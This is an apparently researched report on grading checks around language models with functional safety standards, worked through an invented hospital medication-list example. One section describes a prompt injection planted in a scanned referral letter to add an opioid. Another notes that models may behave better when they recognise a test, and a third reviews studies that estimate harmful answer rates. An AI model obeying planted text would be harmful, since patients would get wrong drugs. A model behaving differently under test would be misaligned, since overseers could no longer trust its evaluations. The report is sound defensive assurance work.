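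Developers using ISO 21448 look for an insufficiency and the condition that triggers it. The insufficiency may be in the system's performance. For instance, the hospital's model may misread handwritten changes to a drug chart, in which case the trigger is a patient whose chart has such a change. The insufficiency may also be in the specification. If nobody decided whether the list should include tablets brought from home, the trigger is a patient who brought some. Developers classify possible situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then reduce the known hazardous situations by improving or restricting the system, and search for unknown ones through testing and use.

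This describes an LLM's errors well, and also the errors of a check that runs as built but cannot recognise a wrong dose. The part about misuse fits too, since a hospital can foresee that a family doctor will prescribe from the narrative without opening the medication list. But ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, and it has no scale of integrity levels. A hospital could use its method to learn where the model falls short, but would need another method to decide how good each check must be.

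Failures caused by performance limits can have rates too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts a perception error as a failure if it is large enough, such as missing an object. It then estimates how often these failures happen and how uncertain that estimate is, since reliable components fail too rarely to provide much data. Under this approach, a wrong drug in a medication list would count as a failure, but a misspelling that every pharmacist would understand need not.

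### AI as a third kind of component

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a set of rules from the German electrotechnical association VDE, treats AI as a separate category alongside hardware and software. Putzer and Wozniak, whose paper explains the thinking behind the rules, say this is because engineers train a neural network instead of coding it, and because its requirements are implicit in the training data. They propose a development template, or "blueprint", for each type of AI. The developer starts with the requirements and the performance needed to meet them, and ends with a finished component and a number called λ_AI. This number is meant to play a role similar to λ, the usual symbol for a hardware failure rate. In 2020 Putzer and Wozniak had not settled how to calculate it.

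The slides *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* (Adler, 2022) describe software called an uncertainty wrapper, which estimates the probability that each output is wrong based on three sources of uncertainty. The examples and remedies below apply these sources to the hospital's list.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the trained model | It confuses two drugs with similar names | A better model, or a rule for that pair |
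| Poor input | Part of a scanned chart is illegible | Reject the scan |
| Use outside the intended setting | A children's ward starts using the model | Block the ward until somebody has tested it |

An estimate for each output would let the hospital send the most doubtful lists to a pharmacist. Adler's wrapper relies on signals such as a rain sensor and satellite position, which indicate when a camera's images are likely to be poor or when the system has left its intended area. Ward notes have no obvious equivalent. The hospital could measure scan quality or the number of drugs on a chart, but a clear, short chart can still lead to a wrong list.

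VDE published the current edition of the part on developing AI components in July 2025 (VDE, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems*, 2025). The rules carry little legal weight. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, says they are not a harmonised standard and auditors are unlikely to demand them. The institute also notes that the rules cover only systems that pursue goals independently, which excludes software that detects cancer on a scan. They probably also exclude a model that drafts lists for a pharmacist, but probably cover an agent that sends orders to the pharmacy by itself. The idea of measuring uncertainty may spread further through Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a German project that contributes to an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

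The rival treatments differ mainly in what a developer should do next. If the error is a systematic failure, the developer looks for its cause. Under ISO 21448 the developer looks for the situations in which the model falls short, and under the VDE rules the developer estimates the remaining uncertainty. A deployer can do all of this for the same error. In the terms of IEC 61508, the best description is probably "systematic fault with a measurable rate of activation", because nothing in the model wears out and only a change to the system will remove the fault. Randomness in choosing tokens does not change this, because a model without it can still repeat the same wrong dose every time.

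### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function (its usage level) and by whether developers have methods for showing that it is safe enough. TR 5469 does not mention language models, so the examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible language model example |
|---|---|---|
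| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A judge that releases or blocks medication lists |
| A2 | Part of the system, but cannot make its decisions | A tool that diagnoses faults in the checking software |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes the code of the check |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model that writes the code of a warning display |
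| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The model that drafts the lists |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of sufficient separation | A model on another system that drafts appointment letters |

The answer to the second question is a technology class. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

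| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | A set of requirements suited to the level | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Developers find the requirements for class II by considering three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they name the properties they want, choose methods that provide them, and set criteria for accepting the result. The model must finish learning before anyone uses it at levels A1 to C, and may continue learning in operation only at level D.

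### Where a language model would fall

An LLM is not in class I, because nobody can review billions of learned parameters as they would review code. Whether it is in class II or III depends on the additional methods. For class II, TR 5469 recommends that developers define the intended use precisely, link the training and test data to each risk from the hazard analysis, and keep the two sets of data independent. Many of the tests also need a reliable source of correct answers.

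An open chatbot belongs in class III because nobody can define its use precisely. The hospital's medication list has a narrow use, and a drug chart supplies most of the correct answers. But a hospital that rents its model does not know what data the vendor trained it on, so it cannot link that data to its risks or rule out that the test cases were in that data. A rented general-purpose model therefore seems to belong in class III even when its use is narrow. There is a reasonable case for class II if a developer trains a small model for one task on known data and restricts its output to fixed fields.

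On a strict reading, TR 5469 counts against the idea of putting an external check around an LLM. Its example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The hospital's drafting model does this, and the table lists no methods for class III at level C.

One way out is to move the model to level D by making the check's adequacy independent of the model's error rate. The hospital could size the check as if all 73,000 lists a year were wrong:

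Permitted miss rate = 0.1 ÷ (73,000 × 5%) = 0.0027%, or about one in 36,500

That would be within SIL 4 on the per-demand scale, and 50 times stricter than the 0.137% limit that accounts for the 2% error rate. No human reviewer or LLM judge comes close to meeting it. Software that compares fixed fields with the drug chart might meet it, because it detects mismatches equally reliably whether they are rare or common. The strict reading is probably harsher than intended, though, because the scope of TR 5469 expressly includes non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment.

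André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised a draft of the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. They expected the draft report to become final in mid-2022. They objected that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, and not on any feature of the technology. This is close to circular, since the report exists because those standards do not deal with AI. They suggested assessing AI by the characteristics that the report discusses elsewhere, such as how far anyone can explain a model's decisions.

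The published text still defines the classes by the available standards and methods. It calls those characteristics highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for turning them into a class. Two experts could therefore put the same LLM in different classes without either making a mistake.

Steimers and Bömer also objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the application is. For grading checks, this is the more serious problem. An LLM judge that blocks wrong medication lists and one that stops a machine from crushing a worker's hand are both at level A1, however severe or frequent the harm. The levels show how directly a safety function depends on AI, so the hospital still needs an integrity level or a permitted miss rate to decide how good the check has to be.

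### The third edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. The scope of the 2025 draft, which the British standards body BSI published as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, and covers class II software only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs such software. A server could therefore have a SIL even though the language model running on it could not.

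The draft is not yet a standard, and the third edition is due in early 2027. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, records that voting closed on 13 November 2026 but does not give the result. Its entry still lists the AI classes among the changes, so the version put to the vote seems to include them.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 seems to be further behind. Its first part contains requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its third part gives examples, and Serbia's standards institute lists that part as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II software to an unfinished document.

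In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to the safety specialists' mailing list, Ladkin (2025) explains why the work is split in two. None of the people Ladkin knows who work on the third edition see how a deep neural network could meet the software requirements of IEC 61508. Many of them are working instead on TS 22440, which will detail how engineers may use such networks if the networks are encapsulated (enclosed within a larger system). BSI says the series also covers conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. A non-AI check on an LLM's output is such a function, so TS 22440 may be more useful to a deployer than the third edition.

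### The same request and a different answer

A measured error rate is useful only if the system still resembles the one that was measured. Engineers usually expect a conventional program to give the same output for the same input and state. LLMs often give different outputs, even at temperature zero, because rounding in their calculations can depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

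The program is still deterministic, since the other users' requests are part of the server's state. But the hospital cannot see or control those requests, so for its purposes the result is random. TR 5469 also says that a deterministic model's outputs can seem probabilistic, but it attributes this to complicated surroundings. It does not discuss rounding, or software that deliberately picks tokens at random.

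A single test is weak evidence because the model's output varies. If the model gets one patient's list wrong one time in ten, it will pass a test 90% of the time. The hospital would have to generate the list 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Variation also makes errors hard to investigate, because the model may write a correct list when an engineer repeats the request. The hospital should therefore keep every draft, along with the exact input and the model version.

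An external check does not need the model to be repeatable, because it examines the text that will reach the patient. The check itself must be repeatable, because if an LLM judge can reject a list and then pass the identical list a minute later, a hurried staff member could get a rejected list through by resubmitting it.

### A component that changes

IEC 61508 allows changes to a safety system but requires engineers to analyse the likely effects first, then return to whichever phase of the work the change affects. In conventional software, engineers can often limit the analysis to the altered code and whatever depends on it.

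This hardly works for a trained model. TR 5469 explains that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, and that developers cannot test each influence separately. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, mentions research from Cambridge in which training on the same data in a different order produced networks that behaved differently. So a vendor's assurance that an update only improves the handling of dates is no reason to skip the tests on doses.

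A vendor that hosts the model can replace it without the hospital doing anything, so the hospital may not know about the change. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, the permitted miss rate would halve to 0.068%, and a check that had only just met the old limit would let through twice as many errors as the hospital allows. If the vendor replaced a model that serves as the check, the measured miss rate would no longer apply. The practical remedies are a contract that fixes the model version, notice before the vendor withdraws that version, and a new measurement before the hospital switches to another.

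Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as its surroundings change. TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of this. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example when the hospital introduces a new drug or a new chart layout. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input, for example when a new guideline lowers the maximum dose for elderly patients. Retraining can help with both, but it changes the component, so somebody has to measure it again.

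### Inputs that somebody has chosen

Averaging over inputs makes sense only if nobody is choosing them to cause errors. An attacker looks for the inputs on which the model or the check fails most often, so a miss rate of 0.1% on ordinary errors is very weak evidence of how often the check will miss an attack. If the model samples its tokens at random, the attacker can also improve the odds by repeating the same input. A planted instruction with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

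TR 5469 separates two kinds of hostile input. One kind breaks the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and ordinary information security standards deal with it. The other makes the model compute a wrong output while the software runs normally, and existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient to deal with it. The report's examples are mostly attacks on image recognition, such as putting a sticker on an object, which changes the network's output. The hospital equivalent would be a sentence in a scanned referral letter that instructs the model to add an opioid to the list.

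The report describes several defences, including training on examples of attacks and software that cleans the input, but notes that two well-known input-cleaning defences have failed in some scenarios. It also notes that inputs designed to fool one model often fool models with a different architecture. A second LLM may therefore add even less protection against attackers than it does against ordinary errors.

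The draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but refers them to separate security standards for the protective measures. The hazard analysis should therefore record who can supply text to the model and what they might gain. TR 5469 suggests that developers may sometimes leave out protection if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This exception may not cover a patient who tampers with the referral letter to obtain opioids, because the tablets may end up with somebody else.

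When strangers can influence a class of output, the hospital should give more weight to checks that do not interpret text. An instruction planted in a letter can change the medication list the model writes, but it cannot change the drug chart or the arithmetic of a dose limit. If the list includes an opioid and the chart does not, software that compares them will stop the list whatever the letter says, provided the letter's author cannot edit the chart.

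## Proving that a check is good enough

The invented hospital can't rely on software that compares each medication list with the drug chart until someone has shown how rarely it misses an error. The software may miss at most 0.137% of wrong lists, or one in 730. Stopping the first 100 wrong lists it receives wouldn't show that it meets this limit, because a check that missed 1% of wrong lists, about seven times the limit, would have a 37% chance of doing the same.

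### The rule of three

If a check misses a share *p* of wrong lists, the probability that it stops *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital needs a run so long that a check with an unacceptable miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

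After *n* trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The hospital's check must therefore catch 3 × 730 = 2,190 wrong lists without a miss. The model produces four wrong lists a day, so the test takes about 547 days. If the hospital allows a miss or two, the test takes longer.

| Misses allowed | Wrong lists needed | Days at four a day |
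|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,190 | 547 |
| 1 | 3,463 | 866 |
| 2 | 4,596 | 1,149 |

The hospital has to choose the row before it starts the test, because extending the test each time the software misses something gives a bad check several chances to pass.

A check that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing the clean test of 2,190 lists. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one error in 21,000. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a check is bad.

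The test also depends on somebody noticing the misses. At an error rate of 2%, 2,190 of the 109,500 lists are wrong, and a person has to find them without relying on the software. Reading every list at two and a half minutes each would take about 4,560 hours. The hospital should probably have a pharmacist do this during the test anyway, since nobody has yet shown that the software is safe to use alone. But if the drug chart is wrong and the pharmacist consults only the chart, neither the pharmacist nor the software will detect the error, and the hospital will wrongly record a run without misses.

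### Planted errors and real ones

Planting errors is much faster. Software can process 2,190 deliberately altered lists in minutes, and the hospital already knows which ones are wrong. Testing human reviewers takes longer because the hospital would have to hide the planted errors among a realistic number of correct lists. Otherwise, reviewers would see errors so often that they would be more alert than usual.

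The result applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. Bishop (2017), in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a thread on the safety specialists' mailing list, warns that a bound from statistical testing holds for one specified mix of inputs. Jones (2017), replying in the same thread, quotes a rule for adjusting the bound when the mix differs:

Miss rate in use ≤ miss rate in the test × largest value of (share in use ÷ share in the test)

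Suppose handwritten changes to the chart cause 20% of the hospital's real errors but only 5% of the planted ones, and no other kind is so underrepresented. The largest ratio of real share to planted share is then 4, so a test on 2,190 planted errors with no misses supports a limit of 0.55% instead of 0.137%. If the hospital planted no errors of some kind that does occur, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no limit. Strictly, the rule concerns single inputs, so applying it to kinds of error assumes that the planted examples of each kind are as hard to spot as the real ones.

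Extra tests of rare inputs make the bound less sensitive to the mix, although Jones points out that this helps only with some changes. If the hospital plants 2,190 errors of each of ten kinds and the software catches them all, the bound holds for any mix of those ten kinds but doesn't cover any other kind.

In Bishop's example of nuclear protection systems, engineers can define the mix because the plant's safety analysis estimates how often each kind of incident will occur. The hospital can learn its own mix by collecting real errors, but the rule of three applies here too. Three months of operation yield about 360 wrong lists. A kind of error that never appeared among them could still make up 0.8% of all errors, and if the software missed all of those, it would exceed its limit sixfold. The hospital still needs about 2,190 real errors to rule out an unseen kind that makes up 0.137% of all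 errors.

The hospital does not have to wait, though. The model can draft lists from the records of patients who left over the past 18 months, which would produce roughly the right number of genuine errors. The reading would still take 4,560 hours, but several people could share it. This is probably the best evidence the hospital can get.

### The table in Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 (IEC, 2000) contains a similar calculation for existing software with a record of use, such as operating systems and compilers. For SIL 4, the annex requires 300,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%. These figures are 3 and 4.6 divided by 10⁻⁵, the strict end of the SIL 4 band.

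*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the less strict end of each band in its table, so its numbers are ten times smaller. The table below applies both conventions to all four levels.

| SIL | Strict end, 95% | Strict end, 99% | Loose end, 95% | Loose end, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
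| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 30 | 46 |

A vendor could therefore claim SIL 2 after the check catches 300 wrong lists in a row or 3,000, depending on the convention. The hospital should ask for the number of lists instead of the level, since catching all of 300 wrong lists shows only that the check misses fewer than 1% of errors.

The annex allows people to add up experience from several sites. If 500 hospitals used the same product, they would produce 2,190 wrong lists in little more than a day. Four conditions limit this:

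- every site must run an identical version of the software;
- the inputs must have a similar profile;
- each site must have an effective system for reporting and recording failures;
- the mathematical assumptions must hold, including that demands are independent.

Few hospitals would meet the third condition. If nobody compares the passed lists with another source, 500 sites can report no failures even if the check has missed errors.

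Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They want stricter conditions, with perfect detection of failures and an identical distribution of inputs, where the annex accepts a similar one. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode, and stops performing its safety function, when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally does in the new one, years of operation without failure cannot be used to predict failures in the new setting, even though the inputs differ only in that combination. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

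They also require a program to be deterministic and to carry nothing over from one demand to the next. An LLM judge may fail the first requirement because its verdicts can vary, but the rule of three still works for its average probability of missing an error if each list arrives in a fresh session. Carrying something over is a more serious problem. When a judge reads a day's lists in one batch, its verdict on one list can be influenced by the others. People may also become less careful during a session, as Anthropic's paid testers did, so a test on fresh reviewers would overstate how well they do later.

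The third edition of the standard, now close to publication, revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples on software "proven in use", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The entry mentions no new numbers, and the rule of three would hold whatever the wording.

### What testing cannot reach, and what prior evidence adds

The required number of trials grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Some aircraft functions need a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours. To show this, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Ladkin and Littlewood rely on two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and one by Butler and Finelli, and conclude that statistical evidence alone is rarely enough for critical software. They see significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards.

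For the hospital, the obstacle is the number of trials. Its target needs thousands, which is feasible. But if it followed the strict reading of ISO/IEC TR 5469 and allowed only one miss in 36,500, it would need 109,500 wrong lists, which would take 75 years to occur in normal use.

Clean operation also predicts the future less well than one might hope. Suppose the hospital starts with no opinion about the miss rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean lists, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is:

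(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 2,190 clean lists, the chance of no misses in another year's 1,460 lists is only 60%. When the number of future lists equals the number of past clean lists, the chance is about one half, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

Other evidence can shorten the test. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that combines a record of clean operation with evidence that a program has no faults, an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one belief, the probability θ that the program is free of relevant faults, and then assumes the worst about everything else. Here the worst case is that, if the program has faults, its miss rate is just above the limit, where a test is least likely to expose it. With *L* as the chance that such a program passes the test, the remaining doubt is:

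Probability that the check is too weak = (1 − θ)*L* ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)*L*)

For the hospital's limit, bringing this down to 5% takes the following number of clean lists.

| Prior probability of no relevant faults (θ) | Clean wrong lists needed | Days at four a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,753 | 938 |
| 50% | 2,149 | 537 |
| 80% | 1,137 | 284 |
| 90% | 545 | 136 |

Strong prior evidence shortens the test by more than a year, but if the evidence is weak, the test has to run longer than it would under the rule of three. If θ is zero, testing without failures can't remove the doubt, however long it continues.

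This favours simple checks. An engineer can argue that a short program comparing fixed fields has no faults, perhaps with a formal proof that it handles every possible list. Nobody can argue this for an LLM judge, since every judge researchers have measured misses something. The method's weakness is that θ is a subjective estimate. An engineer who is proud of the program may say 90% where a critic would say 50%, which changes the result by 401 days.

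### Estimating rare failures of the model itself

A hospital may also worry about rare outputs from the drafting model, such as a list that adds a lethal dose of an opioid. Several recent papers estimate the probability of rare outputs with fewer samples than the rule of three requires. Nearly all of them measure the model, so they help predict how often a dangerous demand will reach the check, but not how often the check will miss it.

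Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by repeating harmful requests. They sent 313 of them to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. To estimate such probabilities without 10,000 samples, they used importance sampling:

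1. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added the difference to the model to make a less safe version.
2. They kept this version close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimate.
3. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marked the harmful ones.
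4. They weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability, and took the average over all samples.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original does so one time in 10,000. A set of 500 samples from the unsafe version would include about 50 harmful answers, each with an average weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's rate. With 500 samples from the original and no harmful answers, the hospital could claim only that the rate was below 0.6%.

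The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model does not have, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate. The method also gives an estimate, not an upper limit. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing will warn the user.

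Each estimate applies to one request, and harmless rewording can change it greatly. The probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with this variation between requests. It estimates the probability of bad behaviour for each request in a test set, then uses the highest values to forecast the worst request among the far greater number that users will send. The underlying formula is:

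P(at least one of *n* requests is above a danger threshold) = 1 − P(one request is below it)ⁿ

If one patient record in 10,000 is above the threshold, the hospital is almost certain to encounter one in its 73,000 lists a year. The forecast is reliable only if future requests resemble those in the test set, and the paper suggests using past requests or a small trial release to make this likelier. Angell and colleagues tested the idea on 7,725 reworded requests and accurately forecast the results for 70% of them from the other 30%. However, the random split probably put rewordings of the same question in both groups, which would have made the task easier than forecasting for new subjects.

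*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful. An upper bound would be more useful. The method treats all possible answers to the prompt as a tree, in which each branch is a token with a known probability, and explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, the method adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because unexplored branches can only add to it.

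In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their method proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least one in 1.7 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 4.9%. (Their interval is two-sided, so the rule becomes about 3.7 ÷ *n*.) A lower bound can prove only that a model is not safe enough, so a hospital that wants to prove its model is safe enough still has to get an upper bound by counting samples.

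Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply a method from reliability engineering that takes more account of how people use the model. They weight each kind of task by how often users request it, and use results on one task in their estimates for related ones. They then calculate the probability that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. Experts disagree about what to believe before a test, so the method uses a set of starting beliefs and gives a range of results.

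In a simplified version, suppose an optimist expects the hospital's check to miss 0.1% of errors and a pessimist expects 5%, and each gives that belief as much weight as evidence from 100 lists. After 2,190 clean lists, the optimist expects a miss rate of 0.004% and the pessimist 0.22%, so they still disagree about whether the check meets the limit. After 5,000, the pessimist's figure falls to 0.098% and they agree that it does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents whose steps depend on one another.

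The method that would transfer most easily to a check comes from mathematics tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered around particular values. For one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method identifies which values cause trouble, tests them more often, and corrects the estimated failure rate for the extra testing. In the best case, it matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer runs. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

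A hospital could generate wrong lists in the same way, by varying the drug, dose and type of error, and search for the combinations its check misses. But the method has to learn from failures, so it can't help if the check never fails in the search. Kim, Gu and colleagues left out cases with too few failures.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers, so it also works on rented models. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 runs. However, the prompts are strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against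 reading the results as rates in real use. Planted errors have a milder form of the same problem.

| Method | Risk covered | Result | Model or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to one request | Estimate | Model |
| *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* | The worst request at large scale | Forecast | Model |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Harmful answers to one request | Guaranteed lower bound | Model |
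| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Failures over a mix of tasks | Range of probabilities | Model |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Wrong answers to generated problems | Estimate with a confidence interval | Model, but adaptable to a check |
| Eshra and colleagues | Extreme answers to artificial prompts | Estimate | Model |
| Rule of three | Misses on a known mix of errors | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Check |

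### Whether HB-Eval's scores support a SIL

A deployer might prefer to buy a product that already has an integrity level. *HB-Eval* (Adam, 2026), a preprint from June, proposes a way to link the reliability of AI agents to SILs and ASILs. It reports 14,000 evaluations of 14 models on tasks such as drug interactions and emergency planning. In 80% of the trials, Adam introduced a fault, such as a failed tool or corrupted information. The models are eligible for one of three tiers, depending on their success rate and several other scores.

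The success rates are far too low for the levels assigned to them. Even SIL 1 requires a failure rate below 10% of demands, according to the bands listed in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

| Tier | Success required | Failures allowed | SIL in HB-Eval | SIL band for that failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 60% | Just under 40% | Uncertified to SIL 1 | None |
| 2 | Over 80% | Just under 20% | SIL 1 to 2 | None |
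| 3 | Over 95% | Just under 5% | SIL 2 to 3 | SIL 1 |

An agent that failed 4.9% of the time would qualify for the top tier on this score, but that failure rate is about 49 times the SIL 3 limit of 0.1% of demands. The other scores, which cover qualities like efficient planning and readable reasoning, can't compensate for that gap.

An agent may fail less often in normal use than in Adam's trials, which are deliberately difficult. That is a weak defense of the thresholds, because a SIL describes how a safety function performs when something has gone wrong, as it has when a fault occurs. To convert the scores into a rate for normal use, Adam would need to know how often each fault occurs, and the preprint says the fault types do not represent the frequencies in any real deployment.

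The sample is also too small to demonstrate the highest safety integrity levels. Most models had about 1,000 trials, and even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That is enough for the less strict part of SIL 2 but not for SIL 3.

Some of the results contradict the preprint's rules. It places GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B in Tier 1, which requires a success rate above 60%, but their rates were 45.9% and 42.2%. It also gives a 91% probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true success rate is above 80%, although the model succeeded in 79.5% of its trials. For about 1,000 trials, the preprint's formula gives a probability of roughly one in three.

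The preprint's demonstration on a live agent raises a different doubt, about whether an "unsafe" verdict reflects a risk of harm. The agent's plan for responding to a cyberattack got that verdict because one part was longer than necessary. Adam added an instruction to be concise, and the next plan was judged "safe". Brevity may be useful in an emergency, but no hazard analysis connects the plan's length to harm here.

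Adam concedes much of this. Adam describes the preprint's mapping as guidance, not certification, and acknowledges that nobody has used a hazard analysis to link its scenarios to real hazards or compared its levels with past incidents. The preprint provides some evidence that agents do worse when their tools and data fail, especially when several faults occur at once. But it does not support any of the SILs in its table, so a hospital should not accept them from a vendor.

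### Evidence that goes out of date

A proof of the miss rate covers one version of a check and one mix of errors. An update counts as a modification, so the tally of clean lists for an LLM judge returns to zero when the vendor replaces the model. If that happens every six months, the 547-day test would never finish. The judge would meet about 730 real errors between updates, so the lowest miss rate the hospital could show from normal operation would be 3 ÷ 730 = 0.41%, three times its limit.

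Comparison software that the hospital controls does not have this problem, but the evidence for it can still go out of date. An update to the drafting model or a change in users may alter the kinds of error the model makes. If a kidney ward started using the system, complicated dose adjustments might rise from 5% of errors to 15%. By the rule that Jones quotes, the proven limit would then triple to 0.41%, even though nobody had changed the comparison software. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in normal use, which makes any test result for an LLM weaker evidence.

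The hospital should repeat the planted-error test after every change, with new errors each time so that nobody can tune the check to the old ones. For comparison software this might take a day, mostly to prepare the errors. The hospital should also keep looking for misses in normal use, for example by comparing yesterday's lists with the pharmacy's records. If a change raised the miss rate to ten times the limit, an error would get through about every 18 days, so the hospital would probably find out within a few weeks.

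## Schemes already in use that grade checks by consequence

Schemes in use today require far less evidence than 2,190 clean lists. Most define their grades of checking in words, and the oldest cover the software tools that engineers use to build cars and aircraft.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

A compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program, and a test tool can report a pass when the program has failed. ISO 26262 therefore requires car makers to decide how much confidence they need in each tool, based on its tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related work or hide one, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection is the confidence that some step will prevent the malfunction or catch the resulting error, rated high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). These two ratings determine the tool confidence level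 (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. Developers must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, and the choice of method depends partly on the product's ASIL. They can cite a record of past use, assess how the vendor developed the tool, validate the tool against its requirements, or use a tool that the vendor built to a safety standard. For ASIL D, the standard recommends the last two methods over the others.

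The tool confidence levels in ISO 26262 are the closest precedent for grading checks on language models, because a tool that often makes mistakes can still be at TCL1, the level that requires no tool qualification, if later steps reliably catch them. The standard requires "high" confidence that those steps will catch the mistakes, but this is a judgement, and the standard sets no miss rate for them. Car makers also have months to find a tool's error before the car is first driven, while a patient may act on a wrong medication list the same evening.

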